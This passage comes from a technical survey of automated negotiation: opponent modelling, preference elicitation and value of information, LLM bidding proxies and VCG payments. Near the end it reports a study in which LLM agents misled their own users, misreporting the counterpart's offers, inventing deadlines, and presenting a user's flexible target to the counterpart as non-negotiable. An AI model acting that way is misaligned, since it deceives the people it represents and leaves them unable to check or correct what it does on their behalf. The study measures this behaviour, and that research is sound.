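| 3 | upfront | yes | fast | 5 |
| 4 | upfront | yes | slow | 4 |

Payment stays the same three times, the warranty twice and delivery never. With ε = 0.1, the estimated weights are 0.42, 0.36 and 0.22. The true weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, so the model ranks the three issues correctly.

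The option scores are less reliable. "Warranty" and "no warranty" each appear in two offers, so they get equal scores, although a warranty costs the supplier 2. The count gives a late concession as much weight as an opening demand. It also misleads the agent if the counterpart bluffs by holding firm on a minor issue.

Frequency models remain in use because they are simple. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a competitive negotiating agent that updates such a model after every offer it receives and uses the estimates to help decide when to concede.

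### Scoring hypotheses against an assumed concession

Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent starts with a list of possible preferences and works out how well each one explains the offers. Each hypothesis ranks the issues by importance and gives every issue a shape. The counterpart's satisfaction may rise with the quantity in question, fall with it, or peak somewhere in between. If *r*ᵢ is an issue's rank, from 1 for the least important to *n* for the most important, its weight is

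*w*ᵢ = 2*r*ᵢ / (*n*(*n* + 1)).

Three issues therefore have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Under hypothesis *h*, the value of an offer *b* to the counterpart is *u*(*b* | *h*), the weighted sum of the values of the options in *b*.

The agent doesn't know what the offer is really worth to the counterpart, so it assumes a steady concession. The opening offer is worth 1, and each later offer is worth 0.05 less than the one before, so after *t* further offers the assumed utility is *u*′ = 1 − 0.05*t*. A hypothesis is more credible the closer its own figure comes to this one:

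P(*b* | *h*) ∝ exp(−(*u*(*b* | *h*) − *u*′)² / 2σ²).

The number σ expresses how unsure the agent is about the concession pattern. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each hypothesis:

P(*h* | *b*) = P(*h*) P(*b* | *h*) / Σ P(*h*ₖ) P(*b* | *h*ₖ).

Suppose the supplier opens with fast delivery, upfront payment and no warranty. The opening offer shows which options the supplier likes best, but not which issues matter most, because a negotiator's first offer is assumed to contain the favourite option on everything. The buyer's agent considers two hypotheses equally likely. Either payment matters most to the supplier, then the warranty, then delivery, or the order is the reverse. The supplier's second offer changes only the delivery, from fast to slow. With σ = 0.2, the update looks like this:

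| | Payment matters most | Delivery matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the offer | 50% | 50% |
| Utility of the offer under the hypothesis | 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83 | 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.50 |
| Assumed utility | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood (without the common factor) | 0.844 | 0.080 |
| Probability after the offer | 91% | 9% |

The agent can now average over the hypotheses to estimate how the supplier would receive a counteroffer. Before the second offer, asking for a warranty and asking for later payment looked equally acceptable, since either change to the opening offer would have left the supplier with an expected value of 0.67. After the second offer, the expected value falls to 0.53 for later payment but stays at 0.67 for the warranty, so the agent should ask for the warranty.

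One offer was enough only because the agent used a low σ, which gave its assumption a lot of weight. With σ = 0.5, the probability that payment matters most would have risen to just 59%. A supplier who cared most about delivery but made one large early concession would have sent the same offer, and the agent would have been 91% sure of the wrong hypothesis. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore warn against setting σ too low.

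Their agent uses the model in a fixed way. Among the offers that are about equally good for itself, it picks the one with the highest expected utility for the counterpart. It lowers its own target only when no such offer improves on the last one. They tested this on a service contract with four issues and 810,000 outcomes, always against the same opponent:

| Agent's strategy | Agent's utility | Opponent's utility |
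|---|---|---|
| Bayesian opponent model | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Offers similar to the opponent's, no learning | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Concessions without regard to the opponent | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Learning the opponent's preferences helped both sides compared with conceding blindly. It added much less to a strategy that already made offers resembling the opponent's. However, that strategy relied on public knowledge about which options are similar, and the Bayesian agent did equally well without that knowledge.

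The list of hypotheses quickly becomes too long. With *n* issues and *m* possible shapes per issue, there are *n*! × *m*^*n* hypotheses, which is 12 million for five issues and ten shapes, and about 4 × 10^16 for ten issues. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore built a second version that updates each weight and each shape separately, using the current averages for everything else. With ten candidate values per weight and ten shapes per issue, ten issues need only 200 hypotheses. In a labour negotiation with ten issues, this version got a better agreement for itself than the other strategies did. Without prior knowledge of the domain, however, it sometimes made an offer that was worse for both sides than one of its earlier offers.

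### Requirements that depend on each other

Both kinds of model are weighted sums, so neither can represent a supplier's preference for delivering fast if the buyer pays upfront and slowly otherwise. In *Learning opponent's preferences for effective negotiation*, Aydoğan and Yolum (2010) learn a description of what the counterpart will accept, rather than its utilities. In their example, a wine seller treats each request from a customer as an instance of an acceptable wine and each offer the customer rejects as an instance of an unacceptable one.

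The seller's program keeps a list of general descriptions that together cover everything the customer might still accept. At first the list contains only "any wine". Suppose the customer asks for an off-dry rosé from Chianti and rejects a sweet one. The two wines differ only in sugar level, so the program narrows the description to "any off-dry wine". The program also keeps a second list of specific descriptions that stay close to the customer's requests, and uses it to pick the most similar wine in stock.

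The standard version of this algorithm fails when the customer has alternatives in mind. Suppose a customer asks for a dry French red and rejects a sweet French rosé, which leaves "any red" and "any dry wine" on the general list. The customer then asks for an off-dry Italian white. Neither description covers it, so the standard algorithm deletes both, leaving the list empty. Aydoğan and Yolum's version adds a new description, such as "any white", that covers the request but none of the rejected offers.

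A list of alternatives can express linked issues. If a customer wants "a dry red or anything French", colour matters only when the wine isn't French. Aydoğan (2010), in *Preferences and Learning in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, writes that the seller doesn't need to know in advance whether the customer's issues are linked. Aydoğan and Yolum (2012) report that the method also worked when the customer's agent used a CP-net, although the seller learns only what is acceptable, not the net itself.

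In the 2010 experiments, 20 students and staff described their wine preferences, and simulated customers with these preferences negotiated with sellers who each stocked 50 random wines. The table shows the average number of rounds in negotiations where all the compared learners found an acceptable wine, and in the last row, where the seller had none:

| Compared with | Rounds, other learner | Rounds, Aydoğan and Yolum's learner |
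|---|---|---|
| Earlier algorithm that allows alternatives | 4.94 | 3.18 |
| Decision tree | 7.50 | 6.48 |
| Bayesian classifier | 6.97 | 6.48 |
| Earlier algorithm, no acceptable wine in stock | 50 | 27.6 |

The saving was largest when no deal was possible, because the earlier algorithm offered every bottle before giving up. The new learner gave up sooner, so it missed some possible deals. It closed 918 of every 925, and with one customer profile it missed about 8%.

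These customers never lowered their demands, so a rejected wine stayed unacceptable. In ordinary bargaining, a party may reject an offer on the first day and accept it just before the deadline, so a program that treats the first rejection as final could rule out the eventual deal.

### Learning the links from earlier deals

A seller with many customers can learn from earlier customers' deals before a negotiation starts. Robu and La Poutré use those deals to recover the utility graph that Robu and Klein's mediator needs. They borrow collaborative filtering from online shops, which use it to recommend products based on what other customers bought.

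For each pair of items, the program calculates the correlation between buying one and buying the other. If *p*ᵢ is the share of past deals that included item *i*, and *p*ᵢⱼ the share that included both *i* and *j*, the correlation is

(*p*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ) / √(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)).

Suppose that 40 of 100 customers bought a printer, 40 bought a scanner and 30 bought both. The correlation is (0.30 − 0.16)/0.24 = 0.58, which suggests that the two are complements. If only six customers had bought both, the correlation would be −0.42, which suggests substitutes. The program draws edges between the items with the strongest correlations, positive or negative.

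Some of these edges will be wrong. If customers buy A with B, and buy either B or C but rarely both, A and C will seldom appear together, and the program may mistake them for substitutes.

During the negotiation, the seller adjusts the values on the graph to fit the individual buyer. When an offer arrives, the seller multiplies the estimated value of the combination the buyer asked for in each group of linked items by 1 + α, and the values of the other combinations by 1 − α. If α is 0.1 and the seller thinks the printer and scanner are worth 20 together to the buyer, an offer that includes both raises the estimate to 22. The seller then proposes the bundle with the largest estimated gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost.

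Robu and La Poutré tested this in 2006 on simulated buyers with 50 items and 75 links. Missing links did much more harm than extra ones. To achieve over 90% of the possible gains from trade, the seller's graph could miss no more than about 15% of the true links. A graph with three times as many links as the buyer's, two-thirds of them wrong, reduced the gains by only about 4%. A seller who is unsure whether a link exists should therefore include it.

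Negotiations took around 40 steps on average and reached 90% to 95% efficiency. For comparison, Robu and La Poutré cite a theoretical limit of about 6,500 queries for learning such a valuation exactly with Lahaie and Parkes's polynomial learner. This favors their method, because it compares an average for an approximate result with a worst case for an exact one. The 40 steps also exclude the work behind the 1,000 past deals the program had. The simulated buyers all shared the same underlying links, but a customer with unusual tastes would get a poor starting graph.

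### Adding what the counterpart says

Negotiators usually explain their offers, and purely numerical models ignore the explanations. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, published in April 2026, add them to Hindriks and Tykhonov's update. A language model reads each message and extracts a signal such as "prefers issue *x*" or "opposes option *y*". Under hypothesis *h*, the probability that a party expresses a preference for issue *x* equals that issue's share of the total weight:

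P(*z* | *h*) = *w*ₓ / Σ*w*ₘ.

The agent multiplies this by the likelihood of the offer *d* that came with the message:

P(*h* | *d*, *z*) ∝ P(*d* | *h*) P(*z* | *h*) P(*h*).

Suppose the supplier says, along with its second offer, that payment before shipping is important. Payment has a weight of 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1/6 under the second, so the remark triples the odds that payment matters most. The probability rises from 91% to 97%, or from 59% to 81% if the agent is less sure about the concession pattern. A remark therefore helps most when the offer alone is ambiguous. The formula treats the offer and the remark as independent evidence, but people often talk about the demand they have just made, so the agent may count the same information twice.

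The researchers tested the method in a simulated dispute about building a sports facility, with six parties, five issues and 24 rounds. Of the 720 possible deals, 21 were acceptable to at least five parties including the two with a veto, and only three were acceptable to all six. GPT-4.1 played every party, and each method had 500 runs:

| Method | All six agree | At least five agree |
|---|---|---|
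| Bayesian model, offers and words | **62%** | 89% |
| Bayesian model, offers only | 56% | **92%** |
| Prompting only, no opponent model | 37% | 76% |
| Language model guesses the others' scores | 32% | 69% |

In every row with an opponent model, all parties used one. When only the leading party used one, the full agreement rate was 46% with words and 45% without them.

Most of the improvement over prompting came from the numerical model of offers, which added 19 percentage points. Using words as well added another six points, which is just under two standard errors, so the evidence that words help is weaker than the evidence that modelling offers helps. The three-point disadvantage in the other column could easily be chance.

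The accuracy of the estimates doesn't explain the results well. The leading party's average squared error was 159 with offers and words, 189 with offers only and 163 when the language model guessed the scores directly. Direct guessing produced the fewest agreements, even though it was more accurate than using offers alone.

Konishi and colleagues assume that the parties' statements are broadly truthful and that each party's utility is a sum over separate issues. A message such as "we can deliver fast if you pay upfront" directly links delivery speed to payment timing, but their signals cannot record that link.

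### Whether agents gain from knowing the other side's priorities

An agent with a good opponent model should be able to concede on what matters little to itself and ask for something valuable in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether language models do this. Some agents were given a ranked summary of the other side's priorities, so they did not have to infer them.

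A buyer and a seller, both played by Qwen3-235B, negotiated over a car with ten terms, including price, delivery, model and warranty. Each had a randomly drawn weighted-sum utility, scaled so that 0 was the walk-away point and 1 the ideal deal. There were 100 negotiations per condition, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen results were:

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Sum | No deal |
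|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing the buyer made almost no difference. Informing the seller helped the buyer, while the seller did slightly worse and more negotiations failed.

The agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to extract beliefs from each agent's written reasoning, and counted a belief as correct if it named one of the counterpart's five most important terms and the right direction. Informed agents passed 70% accuracy by about the middle of the talks. Uninformed agents scored lower, but still better than chance.

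To see what the agents did with these beliefs, the researchers measured two things each time an agent revised its offer. One was how far the offer moved towards what the agent believed the counterpart wanted. The other was the agent's own gain,

*g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(θₖ) Δₖ,

where θₖ is the agent's weight on one of its *K* most important terms and Δₖ the change in its offer on that term. A good trade combines a concession with a positive *g*. In practice, *g* was usually near zero or negative when an agent made a concession, and when only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior ended up with a price within $1,000 of what they got when the buyer gave way. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

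Requiring the agents to state before each offer what they would give and what they wanted in return didn't help. Among informed pairs, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no closer to Pareto efficiency.

A better opponent model would do little to help agents like these individually, because even being given the other side's priorities in the prompt brought them no advantage. It could still help the pair, since the average distance to the nearest Pareto-efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053 when both sides were informed. Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent gained from a much less certain model because it had a rule for turning estimates into offers. Letting a search program choose the offers and a language model handle the conversation might combine their strengths, but Cosentino and colleagues didn't test this.

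The language models in both 2026 experiments date from 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026) studied supply contracts and found that more capable models realised more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Newer agents may therefore make better use of what they know about a counterpart.

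Language-model agents may also need to get better at inferring what the other side wants. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), they reached agreement in nearly all of 160 negotiations but lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of the deals, they missed the issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and changed one detail at a time. Changing only an agent's own stake changed its estimate of the partner's preferences, even though the partner's words and offers were the same.

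## How an agent questions the person it represents

An agent can question its own user directly, but the user's patience is limited, and many possible questions concern deals that the other side would never accept. The agent therefore has to decide which questions are worth asking and when to stop.

### The price of a question

In Baarslag and Gerding's model, the user's utility for each deal lies between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a probability distribution over each deal's utility and can ask the user about a deal to learn its exact utility, at a cost *c*. The agent may propose or accept only deals it has asked about, because any other deal might turn out to be worse than no deal. Its final score is the utility of the agreed deal minus the total cost of its questions.

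Suppose for now that the other side would accept anything. If X is the unknown utility of a deal, the deal's index *z* is the number that solves

*c* = E[max(X − *z*, 0)],

where E stands for the average over the possible values of X. The right-hand side is what an agent that already has a deal worth *z* can expect to gain by learning X. At exactly *z*, the question is worth what it costs.

Suppose a contract is worth either 0.9 or 0.3 to the user, with equal probability, and asking the user which it is reduces the payoff by 0.05. Only the higher value can improve on *z*, so 0.05 = 0.5 × (0.9 − *z*), which gives *z* = 0.8. An agent that already has a deal worth 0.7 should ask, because it will end up with 0.9 or 0.7, an average of 0.8, which is 0.75 after subtracting the 0.05. If its existing deal is worth 0.85, the same calculation gives 0.825, so it should not ask.

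When several deals have unknown utilities, the agent asks about the one with the highest index, and continues as long as some remaining deal's index exceeds the best utility it knows. Suppose there is a second contract, worth 0.7 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its average is higher than the first contract's (0.65 versus 0.6), but its index is only 0.6. The agent therefore asks about the first contract and stops if the answer is 0.9. If the answer is 0.3, it asks about the second. This yields 0.70 on average after query costs. Starting with the second contract yields only 0.675, because the agent then always asks about both. The agent asks about the risky contract first because if the answer is bad, it loses only the cost of the question.

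Baarslag and Gerding proved that this rule is optimal by translating the negotiation into "Pandora's problem", which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. In that problem, someone pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best prize found. A deal's index doesn't depend on the other deals, so the agent can calculate all the indices once and sort them.

The counterpart's likely response also affects what the agent should ask its user. If the counterpart accepts a deal with probability *p*, and the agent expects a utility of α from continuing to bargain after a refusal, the agent replaces X with *p*X + (1 − *p*)α. Suppose the counterpart has a 50% chance of accepting the risky contract, and α is 0.4. The contract is now worth 0.65 or 0.35, and its index falls from 0.8 to 0.55. If the counterpart is certain to accept the safer contract, the agent asks about that one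 and then stops, since the safer contract is worth more than 0.55 whichever answer the user gives.

In 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each, the index rule did better than asking at random, asking about everything, or asking about the deals with the highest expected utility after costs. This held for costs between 0.1 and 0.7 per question. At zero cost the rule did as well as asking about everything, and above roughly 0.65 it was best to ask nothing and break off the talks.

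The simulation drew the user's true utilities from the same distributions that the agent believed in, so the agent's beliefs were guaranteed to be correct. The model also treats every deal as independent, which is tolerable with ten deals but not with a million. When the agent learns that a buyer loves one contract with fast delivery, it learns nothing about the other contracts with fast delivery.

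### Questions that only narrow the range

People find it hard to state an exact utility. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, allow easier questions, such as "Is this deal worth more than 0.75 to you?" The agent plans which offers to make before the deadline, and in what order. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best plan once the agent has the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best plan now. The agent asks the question if its value exceeds the cost of asking.

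In one example, a program sells a household's spare energy to a neighbour. It can offer some battery capacity now or some energy 15 minutes later. The battery deal is worth 0.7 to the household, and the energy deal is worth between 0.5 and 1, with all values equally likely. The neighbour has an 80% chance of accepting each deal. The program has time to offer both and should start with the one it expects to be better.

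| "Is the energy deal worth more than 0.75?" | Its expected utility | Deal to offer first | Expected utility of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 0.75 | energy | 0.712 |
| Yes | 0.875 | energy | 0.812 |
| No | 0.625 | battery | 0.660 |

The two answers are equally likely, and the expected values after them average 0.736, so the question is worth 0.024. If the battery deal were worth only 0.6, the question would be worthless, because the energy deal would have the higher expected value even after a "no" and the program would offer it first whatever the household said.

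*Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation* (Mohammad and Nakadai, 2019) lets the agent choose any cut-off instead of picking from a fixed list. In the energy example, the best cut-off is the value of the battery deal. If that is 0.6, asking whether the energy deal is worth more than 0.6 has a value of 0.0064 rather than zero. At that cut-off, the question is equivalent to the comparison query "Do you prefer the energy deal to the battery deal?", which the household can answer without thinking about numbers.

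Both methods calculate the value of each question as if it were the last, so they can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Finding the best series of questions takes too much computation. Even so, in three small negotiation scenarios, Baarslag and Kaisers's agent did better than one that chose the questions that split its uncertainty most evenly. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as the utility deducted for each question was less than 6% of the maximum possible.

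Mohammad and Nakadai used ten scenarios with 11 to 1,001 possible deals. Their method achieved higher utility than the index rule at every cost, and the difference was significant except at costs below 0.01. This is consistent with the proof that the index rule is optimal, because the proof covers only questions that reveal exact utilities. Their method improved only slightly on an earlier one that used a fixed list of questions. In randomly generated scenarios, methods of this kind took more than a thousand times as long as the index rule to choose their questions. In both studies, the agent's estimates of what the opponent would accept came from the opponent's true utilities, which a real agent would have to infer.

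Mohammad and Nakadai criticize nearly all this work for not using the structure of preferences. *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation* (2024) describes the user's whole utility function by a finite list of numbers, such as the weights of the issues, and looks for the queries that most reduce the agent's uncertainty about them. One answer can then change the agent's estimates for many deals. But the most informative query doesn't always improve the deal, as Baarslag and Kaisers's test of the even-splitting agent showed.

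### A competition with partly known preferences

In 2020, the organisers of an annual contest for negotiating programs made user preferences part of the challenge. Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald (2021) describe the rules and their entry, AgentKT, in *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League*. Each agent received a ranking of some possible deals, including the best and the worst. For a fee, it could ask the simulated user to insert another deal into the ranking, even during the negotiation. One query is equivalent to comparing the new deal with every deal already on the list.

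AgentKT began with one query per issue. It took the user's best deal, replaced the option on that issue with the one from the worst deal, and asked where the result belonged in the user's ranking. The further the deal fell, the more important AgentKT considered the issue. It then asked about three deals it planned to offer.

This works because the league's users had weighted-sum utilities. It would fail for the buyer in the supply-contract example, whose preferences are linked. The buyer's best and worst contracts both include later payment, so the query about payment would return the best contract. The agent would conclude that payment doesn't matter to the buyer, even though the right payment terms are worth twice as much to them as the right warranty.

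The final score was the agent's average utility minus its average query costs:

| Rank | Agent | Utility | Query costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| 2 | Hamming agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| 3 | Shine agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| 4 | AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| 5 | ANGEL party | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AgentKT reached the best deals but came fourth because of the penalty for its questions. It always asked the same number, regardless of how much information the initial ranking contained. Two of the five finalists incurred no penalty, and Ninagawa and colleagues conclude that the initial rankings probably contained enough information, though they don't expect this to hold in general. The winner's small penalty fits the value-of-information approach, but the agents also bargained differently, so we can't tell from the table how much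 any of them gained by asking questions.

### Proxies that guess between questions

All of these agents ask about one deal at a time. People usually explain what they want in more general terms, and a language model can turn such an explanation into estimates for deals that nobody has mentioned. Huang and colleagues tested this in the auction that Lahaie and Parkes built around query learners. Each bidder talks to a proxy, which submits XOR bids as the learners did. The researchers compared the classical XOR learner with three proxies based on a language model:

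| Proxy | Interactions with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Classical XOR learner | 10 |
| Language model chooses the value and demand queries | about 10 |
| Language model also estimates the missing values | 4 |
| The same, plus one open question at the start | 2 |

The gain came from the estimates, and choosing the questions more cleverly made little difference. After a few answers, the language model estimates the value of every other bundle from the description of the auction and the conversation so far. The proxy multiplies each estimate by 0.75 before adding it to the bid, because an estimate that is too high can push the price of a bundle beyond what the bidder would pay. For example, if the model estimated that A and B are worth 12 together to the first bidder in the running example, the proxy would bid 9, which is below the true value of 10.

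The classical learner guarantees exactness only if no bundle is overestimated, and a guess may overestimate one. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid that works like the fastest proxy for the first ten rounds, then switches to the classical learner and multiplies all the remaining guesses by 0.95 in every round. The guesses shrink by about half after 14 of these rounds and by about 90% after 45, while the values that the bidder has confirmed stay the same, so eventually only confirmed values matter.

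In the simulations, the hybrid approximated the bidder's valuation better than the classical learner did throughout the first 50 interactions. The classical learner reached the exact valuation about ten interactions sooner, because the language model had used some of its questions inefficiently. The hybrid is therefore much more useful to an auctioneer who may have to stop early, but it has no advantage if the auctioneer insists on the exact valuation.

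A target of 75% is modest. In the running example, even giving A and B to the first bidder and C to the second would meet it. The method also has to estimate a value for every bundle, which is manageable for six items but not for twenty.

A bigger problem is that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the preferences of all 27 bidders, answered for them and ran their proxies. If the model's output tends to pair a tablet with the matching pencil, the bidder will want both and the proxy will predict this correctly. Huang and colleagues checked that another company's model derived similar values from the same descriptions. This suggests that language models can interpret the descriptions consistently, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences would be as easy to predict.

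### One statement in place of many comparisons

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an improved version of Course Match, the course-assignment system that Budish and Kessler tested. In that version, students enter numbers for the courses as before and then compare pairs of schedules, and a neural network learns from both. In the new design, each student writes a single text describing their wishes, such as having a day off or avoiding two courses that overlap. A language model uses the text to answer about 300 comparisons on the student's behalf.

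In simulations, students who wrote a statement received schedules worth 19.3% more to them than schedules based on their initial numbers alone. When simulated students answered 20 comparisons themselves, the gain was 14.2%. The 95% confidence interval for the 19.3% gain runs from about 13% to 26%, so the statement may not be better than the 20 answers. If the two are equally good, the statement would still be useful if students find writing a paragraph easier than making 20 comparisons, which the study didn't measure.

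The language model was right in only about 72% of its comparisons, so the researchers had to keep its mistakes from misleading the neural network. Let *p* be the probability that the network assigns to the answer it received. The usual training penalty is −ln *p*, which grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. A wrong answer that contradicts everything the network has learned therefore gets the most attention. Soumalias and colleagues use generalised cross-entropy instead, which has the form

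(1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*,

with *q* between 0 and 1. If *q* is 0.5, the penalty can never exceed 2. For an answer that the network considers 1% likely, it is 1.8, compared with 4.6 under the usual formula. With the standard penalty, the gain in schedule value was only 8.3%.

Two other design choices mattered as much. A template required the language model to list the courses in each schedule and check them against the student's wishes before choosing one. Without the template, the model's accuracy fell to 60% and the gain fell to 3.3%, which was not statistically significant. To choose each comparison, the program drew two valuations that were plausible given the answers so far and compared the schedules that ranked highest under each. Random comparisons produced about half the gain.

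Soumalias and colleagues proved that the student's true valuation minimises the training penalty whenever the language model is right more than half the time. The margin in practice is narrower, as they found by replacing the model with a simulated one that made random mistakes:

| Share of correct answers | Change in schedule value |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

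At 55% accuracy the theorem still applies, but students ended up with worse schedules than if the system had ignored the language model. The real model also gained less at 72% accuracy than the simulated one did at 70%, possibly because its mistakes followed patterns, such as repeatedly misreading the same wish, which the network can't average out. A stronger model, o1, exceeded 80% in a pilot, but the researchers stopped the pilot because o1 was too expensive. Much better models have appeared since, so accuracy may now be the smaller problem.

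A larger limitation is that another language model wrote each student's statement, using a list of the student's true values, complements and substitutes that left out nothing important. Budish and Kessler's students made little use of the adjustments on their form, and people who leave things out of a form may leave them out of a paragraph too. The benefit of the statement also depends on how many mistakes students make on the form. When the simulated students made about half as many, the statement improved schedules by only 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. Every course also had unlimited seats, so the study tested how well the system learns what a student wants, not how well it allocates scarce places.

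### Preferences that the user never stated

A value-of-information agent asks a question because it represents its own uncertainty about the answer, so a language model that fills every gap with a guess has no such reason to ask. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested whether models detect when stated preferences don't determine the answer to a question.

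Suppose a student ranks four courses, from best to worst, as A, B, C and D. The ranking shows that A and C together are better than B and D, because A beats B and C beats D. But a proxy would have to ask whether A and D are better than B and C, because that depends on how much better A is than the rest. The researchers gave four models longer rankings, most with 50 or more items, and asked them questions of both kinds.

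All four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b) gave a definite answer to nearly every comparison between bundles that the user's stated preferences left open. They chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. This assumes that users rank bundles by strict priority, as in a lexicographic preference tree, though the users never stated such priorities. Most of the models' answers didn't mention this assumption.

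Letting the models write and run code eliminated the mistakes that came from long lists, but not this one. The models wrote their assumption into the program and got every open bundle comparison wrong. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several options worked better, but when the task was to work out a preference from a partial list of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose this option even when the answer followed from the list. Telling the models not to make assumptions did not reliably help.

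The proxy in the course-assignment study had no such option, since its template ended with a choice between the two schedules. A forced guess does limited damage there because the network allows for error in every answer. It does more damage in a negotiation, where the agent may fail to recognise that it should ask the user and trade away something they care about. Newer models than these four are now in use, and Hosseini and colleagues did not test whether a model that can ask the user at any time would do so.

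### What changes when the user is there

Most studies of negotiating agents give the agent a complete description of the user's preferences and no further input. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared this setup with one in which the agent had to consult a user. The user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, gave some initial guidance, answered questions during the talks and had to approve the final deal. The counterpart's agent had no user to consult. Eight models each played seven bargaining games 100 times in each version, for 11,200 negotiations in total.

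Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, although they had to ask for information that other agents had in their instructions. They made five offers instead of about three and conceded less with each one. The gain was largest in games about a single sum of money, at 36% for the sale of one item and 26% for the division of $100. There was no significant gain in the two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods and each had private values. Those games reward finding out which goods matter most to each side, which is the main purpose of eliciting preferences over bundles.

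The researchers also restricted what the user could say:

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Negotiations in which the agent misled or pressured its user |
|---|---|---|
| Full | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Initial guidance, then only neutral replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Only neutral replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |

About half the benefit therefore came from the first conversation and the other half from consultations during the talks. That supports asking questions during the negotiation, but Pan and colleagues did not account for the demands on the user's time. Baarslag and Gerding's agent would have had to weigh each consultation against the burden on the user.

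Agents also sometimes misled their users, as the last column shows. The most common problem was misreporting, as when an agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 and the real offer was $48. Users couldn't see the conversation between the agents, so approving the deal gave them little protection against a false report. Some agents also pressed their users with invented deadlines. The rate ranged from 1.6% of negotiations for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

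Agents with a user also distorted what they had learned from the user. In 17% of negotiations they told the counterpart that a flexible preference was a fixed limit, compared with 3% for agents without a user. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the counterpart that it was non-negotiable. False or misleading behaviour towards the counterpart rose from 2.6% of negotiations without a user to 5.5% with one, and longer talks explained only about a third of the difference. None of this misconduct was associated with better payouts.

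A language model also judged which messages were misleading, and real users may interrupt, object or lose interest in ways that a simulated user doesn't. In Yang and Nyarko's trial, real people answered a neutral mediator's questions, but only for three minutes and after they had made a deal. People may be less patient with their own agent if it keeps asking questions during a negotiation, and the value-of-information models depend on knowing how much less. Baarslag and Kaisers left measuring that burden to later work.

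## Whether truthful answers pay

People have every reason to answer their own agent honestly, but they may gain by misleading an auctioneer, because their answers help decide who gets what and at what price. In the running example, the first bidder values A and B together at 10, C at 6 and all three at 12, while the second bidder values any bundle containing A at 7. If the auctioneer charged nothing, the first bidder could claim that all three items are worth 20 and get them all. If winners pay what they bid, they have a reason to understate their values. The second bidder can win A with any bid above 6, so it gains by bidding less than 7.

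Bidders can also learn from the questions what others have said. Lahaie and Parkes compute each bidder's prices from everyone's answers. For example, if the auctioneer provisionally gives the first bidder all three items, the price of the three together has to be at least the 7 that the second bidder would pay for A, so the first bidder can infer something about the second from the prices. Lahaie notes that bidders in an auction with many rounds usually reveal only part of their preferences, but can also use the rounds to signal to one another and keep prices low.

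### Payments that reward the truth

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, named after three economists, charge each bidder for the loss that their presence causes the others:

payment = the highest total the others could reach without this bidder − the others' total in the chosen allocation.

The best allocation in the example gives C to the first bidder and A to the second, which leads to these payments:

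| Bidder | Others' best total without this bidder | Others' total in the chosen allocation | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Second | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The first bidder pays nothing because the second would get A either way. The second bidder pays 6 because the first would otherwise get all three items, worth 12, instead of C, worth 6.

If all bidders report their full valuations at once, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy: no lie does better, whatever the others report. A bidder's utility is the true value of what they win, plus the others' reported value for what they win, minus the highest total the others could reach without that bidder. The bidder's report cannot change the last term. The auctioneer maximises the sum of all reported values, so a truthful report makes the auctioneer maximise the sum of the first two terms. If the first bidder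 claimed that all three items were worth 14, they would win them but pay 7, and their utility would fall from 6 to 5. If the second bidder claimed that A was worth only 5, they would lose it.

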